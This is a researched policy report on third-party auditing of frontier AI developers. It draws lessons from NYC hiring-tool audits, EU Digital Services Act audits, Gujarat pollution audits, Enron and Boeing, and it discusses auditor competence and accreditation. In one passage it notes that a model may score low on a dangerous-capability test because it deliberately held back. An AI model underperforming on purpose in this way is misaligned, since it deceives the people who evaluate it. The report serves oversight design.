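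For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked what the students found and invited employers to correct mistakes. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with a job open in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers as a whole.

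The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers make that judgement themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

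The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyer might reasonably advise against publishing a poor ratio, because it could help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year.

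In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and many of the audits lacked demographic data. Missing data can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. The tool also selects 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the tool would have selected 55 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to about 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools could often fail the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8, when such applicants are counted.

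The city agency that enforces the law did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same audits. The staff also made test complaints to the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

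The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding breaches without waiting for complaints. It now has a tougher commissioner and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

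Local Law 144 shows both forms of decoupling. An employer can appear to comply by publishing an incomplete audit. It can also publish a complete audit that shows severe bias and keep using the tool, because the law does not forbid it. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it. However, these audits measure the output of a finished product, so they are better evidence about how to write an audit law than about what an auditor could find inside an AI developer.

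### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The DSA audits are a closer comparison, because auditors examine how a company runs its service. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include identifying and reducing the risks its service poses to society. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the demand for such checks to doubts about the reliability of data that platforms published about themselves.

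The auditors found fault with most of their clients. Of the 19 reports in the first round, published in late 2024, all but Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. The second round, a year later, covered 23 services. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions, one positive with comments (Snapchat) and one fully positive (Stripchat), with two reports not yet published. All three authors work for KPMG, which carries out some of these audits.

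Results for individual duties were much better than these overall opinions suggest. Between the two rounds, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. Gjorgjiev and colleagues see a measurable improvement in compliance. They may be right, but four of the services were new, and the auditors may have become more lenient. The percentages also exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

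Holznagel first criticises these missing conclusions. The accounting firm EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on risk assessment, explaining that the European Commission was investigating the platform and might have contrary evidence. KPMG left out six provisions for TikTok. The auditors therefore gave no conclusions on several of the matters that most worried the regulator. FTI Consulting, however, audited X's risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence that they were robust and effective.

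The audit criteria were another problem. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. It therefore measured Facebook against the words of the Act and, where available, Meta's own definitions. An auditor who works this way is checking whether the company follows its own reading of the law. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's definition of "frequently" starts at seven infringements in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

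The auditors also did little testing of their own. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the company's criteria for scoring risks but apparently did not check whether YouTube had identified the right risks or scored them correctly. EY expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. A comparable audit of a frontier developer would confirm that the company had a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, but would not establish whether its model had them.

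The audits were still useful because they made public how Facebook interprets several of its duties. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* calls the first reports, together with the platforms' own risk assessments, the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these services so far. The European Union's audit rules describe the audits as only one of several sources of information for regulators. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Many of its other investigations have been open since the first half of 2024, before the first audit reports appeared, so those audits cannot have prompted them.

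Experience with the DSA suggests that a company's paid auditor will not always give it a clean report. But if nearly every platform fails, a negative overall opinion does not help readers distinguish a careful company from a careless one. They have to look at the results for each duty to find the gaps.

### Which objections better design can answer

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed schemes could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cited Local Law 144 as too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center had already argued in *Assessing AI* (2025) that assessors need freedom to choose what they investigate and how they describe it. By that standard, EY's audit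 of Facebook was compromised from the start, because its contract excluded legal interpretation.

Several of the objections apply only to poorly designed schemes. A law can require a fixed set of records that developers need anyway, place the duty on the company that holds the evidence, and let a public body update test methods. The law can also define its scope so that companies cannot exempt themselves, and forbid auditors from skipping a subject because a regulator is investigating it. Better design can partly address the lack of standards too, since lawmakers can start with questions of fact and leave judgements about acceptable risk until there is more agreement on how to make them.

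Any audit costs money and risks leaks, and both problems tend to grow with its depth, because an auditor who reads more logs takes more staff time and sees more secrets. Supporters therefore cannot promise an audit that is thorough, cheap and free of security risk, and have to argue that the findings justify the expense and the risk. Some false assurance will also remain, since any auditor can miss a breach and some readers will take a clean report as proof of safety. These drawbacks look small compared with the possible harm when a developer's models could do serious damage on a large scale, but they will often outweigh the benefits of auditing a small firm with a low-risk product.

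Even a well-written law leaves much to the auditor's judgment. Facebook chose EY as its auditor, and X chose FTI Consulting. Both firms worked under the same Act in the same year, but FTI found many more problems. X may have complied less than Facebook, but FTI also examined questions that EY declined to answer.

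## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

The Digital Services Act lets a platform choose its auditor and has the platform pay for the audit. Audits of company accounts work in much the same way, as do the audits that six AI companies have promised the White House. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it is judging has a reason to please that company. Researchers in India have measured how badly this can distort an audit, and what changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

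### What independence means

An auditor is independent if it has nothing to gain or lose from whether the company likes its conclusions. Financial independence means that the fee does not vary with the result, that the auditor owns no part of the company and that it could afford to lose the client. Organisational independence means that the company cannot control the work, edit the report or replace the auditor's staff, and that the auditor never has to judge its own earlier advice. Personal independence concerns team members' own ties to the company, including shares, relatives, previous jobs and hopes of future ones.

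An auditor can be independent in some respects but not others. METR takes no fees from the companies it reviews, but it relies on them for access to their next models, and that reliance can influence an auditor in much the same way as fees.

Full financial independence is hard to achieve in such a small industry. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also serve other kinds of client. Many experts also own shares in frontier developers, which they can't easily sell quickly while the companies are private. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone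 else on the team would have to disclose theirs.

Even honest auditors can be biased, so a promise to be impartial is a weak safeguard. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, the former US environmental enforcement chief Cynthia Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese describe experiments in which auditors favoured a client even though the client was hypothetical. In one experiment, researchers tried to correct the bias by making auditors explain their reasoning to a panel, but the bias got worse.

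### Why a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 in profit from each yearly audit of a developer. Each year, the developer has a 90% chance of rehiring the auditor if its reports are lenient and a 50% chance if they are critical. If the yearly chance of being rehired is *r*, the auditor can expect *r* / (1 − *r*) further contracts, which is nine if it is lenient and one if it is critical. Leniency therefore brings an expected eight extra contracts, or $1.6 million in profit.

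A penalty for false reports could cancel this gain, but it would have to be large. If a lenient auditor has a 5% chance of ever getting caught, the penalty must reach $32 million, which would bankrupt most small firms. If regular rechecks raise that chance to 20%, $8 million is enough. If a public body assigns auditors without regard to their past conclusions, leniency brings in no extra contracts, so the gain disappears unless the developer finds another way to reward the auditor. These figures are invented, but they show why rechecks and assignment can discourage leniency when penalties alone cannot.

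Audits can also become more lenient overall without any auditor changing its behaviour. This happens when lenient auditors win clients from strict ones, until they do most of the audits.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly outside audits of heavily polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. No auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

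In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report what happened when they and the regulator changed these incentives. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges could not audit these plants, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. In the second year, pay depended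 on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

The engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system to see how truthful the auditors' reports were. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the rechecks were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

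The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one, so the improvement came largely from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining. Auditors in the new system still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks, which shows that some false reporting continued.

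About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also raise the estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

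Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecks.

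More inspections did not achieve the same result. A second report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), describes a parallel test in which teams of retired officials raised the number of government inspections per plant from about two to four a year. The plants received more citations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any penalty.

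In 2015, Gujarat made the random assignment of auditors permanent, using software that neither auditors nor officials can influence. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price for their audits. India included random selection in its national rules for environmental audits in August 2025. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the pollution specialist Nivit Kumar Yadav says that audit findings in India rarely become public and warns that such audits may become a formality.

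### What carries over to AI

A pollution reading can be right or wrong, and a second engineer can check it by measuring the same chimney a few days later. A second auditor can check many facts in an AI audit too. If the first auditor reports that the hash of the tested model matched the hash of the released one, the second can recalculate both. They can also check the date of a test or the number of questions it covered. A public body could have a second team repeat a random fifth of such checks, as in Gujarat, if the developer keeps the files. The team would not need to do this within days, because a stored model, unlike a plant's emissions, does not change.

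That kind of recheck isn't possible for a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. Carbon offsets are a closer comparison. An offset is a credit for emissions that a project claims to have prevented. If the project protects a forest, for example, the auditor must judge whether somebody would otherwise have cut the trees down. Project developers choose and pay these auditors. Giles and Coglianese examined 95 projects that had seriously overstated their benefits, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. They found that 64% of Verra's active auditors had approved at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Giles called this "evidence of a structural problem" in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

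The registry Verra objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers deliberately picked bad projects from a total of 2,485. This is a fair objection to using the 64% as a measure of bias, because the 95 projects are 3.8% of the total, and an auditor who approved 30 projects at random would have a 69% chance of including at least one of them. Coglianese says the study addressed whether the failures were confined to one or two bad firms, and the finding does suggest that they were not.

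AI also has fewer auditors than Gujarat did. In Gujarat, 42 firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and their audits were similar enough for one flat fee. A body assigning AI auditors might have only three or four qualified candidates for a particular audit. A flat fee would also reward an auditor for stopping early, even if a suspicious log called for another month's work. An hourly rate paid from a central fund, with a ceiling the fund can raise, would suit AI audits better.

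The owners of the Gujarat plants also had reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has less reason to change, even if the auditor is honest.

### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after concealing debts and losses in off-the-books partnerships. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to a July 2002 U.S. Senate report on Enron's board. Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships, so its auditors had to judge transactions that their colleagues had helped design.

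In March 2001, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request. At a Senate hearing, the chairman of Enron's audit committee said he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management, because "[t]hey would not last very long if they did that."

An investigation commissioned by Enron's board concluded that Andersen had apparently failed in its professional duties. According to CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen replied that the report was a self-review meant to shift blame from the company's leaders. Andersen had an obvious interest in saying so, but the board did share the blame. Members of its audit committee told Senate staff that they had never telephoned Andersen.

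When Enron collapsed, auditors already answered to government agencies and professional bodies (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited. It also made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though companies still pay for the audit. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body with power to register, inspect and fine auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not.

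Boeing's own employees, rather than an outside auditor competing for a contract, did part of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets some employees of manufacturers do this work on its behalf, but Boeing paid and managed its employees who did it. The aeroplane had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change when the agency certified the aeroplane in 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

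In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and forbade manufacturers to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. For AI, the danger would be that a regulator relied on a developer's own safety team and no longer had anyone able to question that team's work, and banning auditors from consulting would not prevent this.

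### Choosing and paying AI auditors

Having a public body assign the auditor would do the most to remove the reward for leniency, because the developer could no longer offer the auditor next year's contract. The body would have to consider only auditors with the right expertise and no conflict of interest, and it should choose among them at random so that a government cannot send a lenient auditor to a company it favours or a hostile one to a critic. Developers will reasonably object to showing secrets to an auditor that also works closely with a competitor. They should be able to reject an auditor for a stated reason of this kind, but unlimited rejections would in effect let them choose the auditor again.

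In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers now fund AI assessment. The alternatives they list are payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, contributions from business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors, an industry-wide levy, or some combination of these. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is little evidence beyond a few studies.

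Insurers want an accurate estimate of risk because they pay for losses, but they pay only up to the policy limit. An insurer that covers a developer for $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of the most extreme risks. Business customers care most about whether the product works for them, and each would prefer that others pay for the audit.

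A levy looks more promising. If six developers each needed an audit costing $1 million, the low end of the estimate for AAL-2, a levy of 0.1% on combined training budgets of $6 billion would pay for all six. The developers would still supply the money, but none could withhold it from an auditor it disliked. The levy should go to an independent fund, because an industry body dependent on the same developers could pressure auditors on behalf of them all.

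Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. The White House pledges instead leave each company to hire its own auditor.

### Rotation and limits on consulting

Rotation, which requires an auditor to leave after a fixed period, limits how friendly the auditor and client become, and a successor may find what the previous auditor overlooked. But under Gujarat's old system, auditors had a three-year limit and still produced false reports on a large scale, because the plant also chose the next auditor. In frontier AI, a new team would also need months to learn a developer's systems, and each change gives more people access to the developer's secrets. Replacing the lead auditor every few years while keeping the firm would avoid much of this delay and exposure, but the firm would still have a financial interest in keeping the developer as a client.

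A ban on consulting would stop an auditor from earning more by advising a developer than by auditing it, as Andersen did at Enron. But the few organisations able to judge a test for dangerous AI capabilities are often the ones that design such tests, so a complete ban would force many of them to choose between auditing and designing tests. A narrower rule could forbid an auditor from assessing anything it had helped to build and require it to publish all its other dealings with the developer.

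### Liability, inspection and protection

If auditors were liable for careless work, a bank that lost money by relying on a false report could sue. But most AI auditors are small. A firm with $5 million in assets cannot cover a $1 billion loss, and the prospect of ruin may deter it from auditing the riskiest developers, where an audit would be most useful. The threat of ruin also does not always prevent careless work. Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a worldwide business at stake and lost it within months of Enron's collapse.

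Auditors can also face lawsuits for being too critical, such as from a developer whose share price falls after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, and stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their models responsibly. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong. A reasonable rule would protect an auditor who reports a problem based on the available evidence, but not one who approves tests without looking at them.

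Because lawsuits come late, Brundage and colleagues also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors. This "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit that could pay its staff more than a government does, and its standards would need government approval. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose fines and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To prevent capture, its money would come from several sources, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Governments might take years to agree on this, but a single country could start sooner with a smaller body.

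Inspection would work best on factual findings, for the same reason that rechecks worked in Gujarat. On matters of judgement, an inspector can check whether the auditor considered the relevant evidence and explained its reasoning, but may not be able to say who is right. It would help to have two auditors assess the same evidence separately and publish any disagreement.

Auditors who find a problem also need protection during the audit. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns. Carl Bass lost his role at Enron because Enron could ask for his removal and his own firm agreed. An AI developer should therefore need the oversight body's permission to dismiss an auditor or have a member of the audit team replaced. Individual auditors should also be able to report a serious danger directly to that body, in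 case their firm is unwilling to upset the client.

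## What a verifier has to know and be able to do

An audit team can be completely independent of a developer and still fail to recognise a breach. In the earlier example, staff tested a checkpoint saved on 2 March but released one saved on 9 March. An honest accountant who had never trained a model might see both dates in the records without realising that a little extra fine-tuning can change which questions the model will answer. Checking how a company develops frontier models takes knowledge from several fields, and it would be hard to find one person who has all of it.

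### The parts of competence

An auditor needs machine learning engineering skills to connect the records to the model. An engineer knows, for example, that mismatched hashes don't prove anyone trained the model further. Engineers can also read training logs and rerun a test under its original settings.

Designing tests for models is a separate skill. A low score on 200 biology questions may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it held back, or that staff gave it poor instructions. A test designer can try better instructions and see whether the score rises. The designer also needs enough statistics to know that a difference of two percentage points on such a test is probably chance and a difference of 14 probably isn't.

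A biologist should judge whether the questions cover the difficult part of making a biological weapon, preferably one with laboratory experience who knows at which steps beginners fail. For tests of cyberattacks, the equivalent expert is someone paid to break into networks with the owners' permission. Governments classify some of this knowledge, so an auditor may need a security clearance just to discuss the results.

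Security specialists find out who could copy the weights, alter a log or connect a test machine to the internet. At Anthropic, one of them could have checked whether the supposedly offline test machines had internet access.

People with these technical skills don't necessarily know how to audit. An auditor has to be able to draw a sample, trace a statement back to its source, keep notes that let someone else repeat the work, and conclude no more than the evidence supports. A good engineer without this training might spend weeks on one interesting anomaly and never check whether the company's list of logs was complete.

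The team also needs a lawyer to work out what the law requires before anyone collects evidence. EY declined to interpret the Digital Services Act when it audited Facebook, so it relied on Meta's own definitions.

Finally, somebody has to judge how the company really makes decisions. An organisation chart may show that the head of safety can stop a release, but the auditor learns more by asking when they last did so and what happened to the launch.

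Research with the Alan Turing Institute, summarised in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), found a similar division among AI auditors in general. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge. All of them need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the client's sector, and to be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society.

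### A competent person, team and body

An individual verifier is competent if they can do a particular task well, but a team must also cover every task and combine the results. For example, a biologist might confirm that the test questions were good, and an engineer might confirm which model customers received. If neither checks that staff put those questions to that model, the audit will miss a breach at that step, even if both did their own work carefully.

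An auditing body needs a good team, but it also has to recruit and train people, assign the right ones to each audit, protect the client's secrets, have someone else review the team's conclusions, and keep working to the same standard after its best engineer leaves. A famous researcher's name on one report is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the organisation's next report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise could subcontract part of an audit or form a consortium. A small group that is excellent at biology tests could then take part without hiring lawyers and security specialists. But each additional organisation gives more people access to the developer's secrets and makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else checked the awkward point. One organisation should therefore sign the report and take responsibility for all of it.

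A verifier needs to know the company as well as the field. Even METR's experienced evaluators needed a third visit to OpenAI to correct their misreading of an agent's name.

### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

The most developed system for checking auditors' competence in AI covers audits of management systems. Certification bodies audit developers for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard for these bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in July 2025 and adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI presents its own difficulties with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.

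An accreditation body oversees the certification body and can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess the certifier's staff and procedures. In the United Kingdom this is UKAS, which has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) from BSI, which sells the British edition, certifiers now have to comply with the standard to work under accreditation.

An accredited certificate shows customers that a certifier has examined the developer's management system and that an accreditation body has examined the certifier. Neither has necessarily examined how the developer made a particular model.

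The final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) prepared before publication shows how the standard approaches competence. It divides a certifier's work into three functions: reviewing the client's application and choosing the team, carrying out the audit, and reviewing the report and deciding whether to grant the certificate. People in the last two functions need six kinds of knowledge:

- the general requirements for AI management systems
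- the relevant standards and certification schemes
- legal obligations
- AI terminology, methods and tools
- the client's business sector
- the client's own products, processes and organisation

Application reviewers need all of the six except the first and last. According to a note in the draft, one person may not have all the necessary competence, so the certifier is expected to appoint a group that does.

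This covers most of what an auditor of a management system needs. But under the draft, each certifier sets its own criteria and the depth of knowledge it requires, so two accredited certifiers could reasonably expect very different things of their engineers. The draft also requires competence in the "technical area" of the client's AI, and its examples include language processing, image recognition, healthcare and fraud detection. A certifier could meet this requirement with people who know language models well but have never designed a test for dangerous capabilities.

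The draft starts its calculation of audit time from the number of people involved in the client's AI work, then adjusts for other factors. This is a sensible starting point for auditing a management system, because more staff means more procedures to check, but staff numbers are a poor guide to the danger from a frontier model. A developer with 200 employees might train a more capable model than one with 2,000.

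Certifiers also need insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' revenue. This protects clients, but it could keep a small specialist group from certifying a company with billions in revenue, even if the group knows more about frontier models than any large certifier.

### Personal qualifications

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* offers a "Lead Auditor" certificate for individuals who want to show that they can audit an AI management system and lead a team. PECB runs the scheme under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people.

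Some of these certificates take little time to earn. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, a training company's guide to its own certificate, recommends 45 to 60 hours of study and 20 to 25 hours of practice. The exam takes 60 to 90 minutes online, and candidates need 65% to pass. Experience of internal auditing is a bonus but not required. After passing, candidates are expected to shadow the first stage of a real audit within 90 days.

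Someone who passes has presumably learned the clauses of the standard and how to write up a finding, which is useful for checking whether a company has the procedures it should have. But about two weeks' work cannot teach a beginner to compare checkpoints or judge a biology test, and the study plan covers neither.

In September 2025, the UK government found it difficult to judge the quality of the existing certificates in AI assurance, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Practitioners interviewed for *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, an article from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, were more positive. One was pleased that individuals could now become certified as ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. Another recommended the Skills Framework for the Information Age, a list of professional computing skills that industry updates regularly.

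Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier audits, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An auditor could then be endorsed in model security without claiming to understand biology. Nobody has yet set up such a programme. A practical exam would suit it better than multiple-choice questions. Examiners could give candidates a developer's records with ten planted faults, including a changed checkpoint and a crashed test, and count how many each candidate finds.

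### Evidence from factory audits

In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that its working conditions met a respected standard. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of that standard, trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the case to introduce a large study of why some auditors report more problems than others.

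They obtained records from one of the world's largest factory-auditing companies, on condition that they did not name it. The records covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, mostly of suppliers of clothes, accessories, electronics and toys. Auditors checked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked exits, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit.

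The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, so permanent differences between factories could not explain the results. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix what auditors find. The company told them it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and that each team needed a qualified lead auditor. If so, it was not choosing its best-trained auditors for the worst factories.

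Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional course their most highly trained member had taken, or about one more for every seven courses. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll. Teams that included someone with a postgraduate degree did not report significantly more violations than other teams.

Auditors reported more violations as they gained experience, but the gains shrank over time. The published coefficients imply that an auditor's first year at the company raised the number of reported violations by about 7%, and the sixth year by less than 3%. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn techniques such as how to detect child labour when no children are present. The researchers suggest that experienced auditors may also grow more willing to overlook violations they consider minor.

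Teams reported 4% fewer violations if at least one member had audited the factory before. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. All-male teams reported about 5% fewer violations than all-female teams and about 7% fewer than mixed teams. The study cannot explain how any of these influences worked.

The study also doesn't show which reports were accurate. In Gujarat, engineers measured the pollution again, but nobody repeated these factory audits to find the true number of violations. A team that reports more violations may be better at finding problems or merely stricter about small ones. The differences between teams are also modest, at less than one violation per audit except where the gap in training or experience is large.

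The result on training is the most useful for AI because it suggests paying for specific practice in finding faults instead of relying on academic degrees, although a doctorate in virology may matter more to an audit of biology tests than a master's degree does to a factory inspection. The 4% loss from sending back the same auditor may be worth accepting at a frontier developer, where a newcomer needs months to learn the systems. Adding one new person to the old team might reduce the loss, but the study cannot confirm this because it counted any team with a returning member as a returning team.

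### Too few auditors

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Clark Hill notes that the law requires auditors with demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models. In a July 2026 Chicago Tribune column, James E. and Chase J. Malackowski argued that the law orders an audit but "describes a profession that does not exist". Bramwell (2026) republished the column for accountants as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*.

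NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) had made the argument at greater length in May, while the bill was still before the legislature. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, pointed out that nobody licenses or supervises frontier safety auditors and that there is no agreement on how they should work. It argued that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice said that if the state wanted audits at all, it should first study whether qualified auditors existed.

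NetChoice is right that there is no established profession, but people can be competent to do this work without one. The clause NetChoice quotes from the bill requires an organisation with experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have the technical expertise. It does not require a licence or previous audits of frontier developers. An accounting firm could perhaps qualify by working with a group such as METR, provided that both were independent of the developer. Without a licence, somebody still has to decide whether such a partnership is good enough.

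NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* calls the shortage argument weak, because the 2028 start gives developers, regulators and auditors time to prepare. A fixed date may also encourage people to enter the field, since few will train for work that nobody is required to buy. But 18 months is a short time to build a profession, which takes more than hiring good engineers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that audits win trust only after a long collective effort to establish professional standards, auditor independence and confidence in the institutions around them.

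It is unclear from the available headcounts whether there will be enough auditors. The UK government estimates that 524 companies in Britain work in AI assurance and that the sector employs about 12,500 people. These figures cover every kind of AI, from hiring software to medical devices, and independent firms make up only a small part of the market. The firms also report difficulty finding people with the full range of skills.

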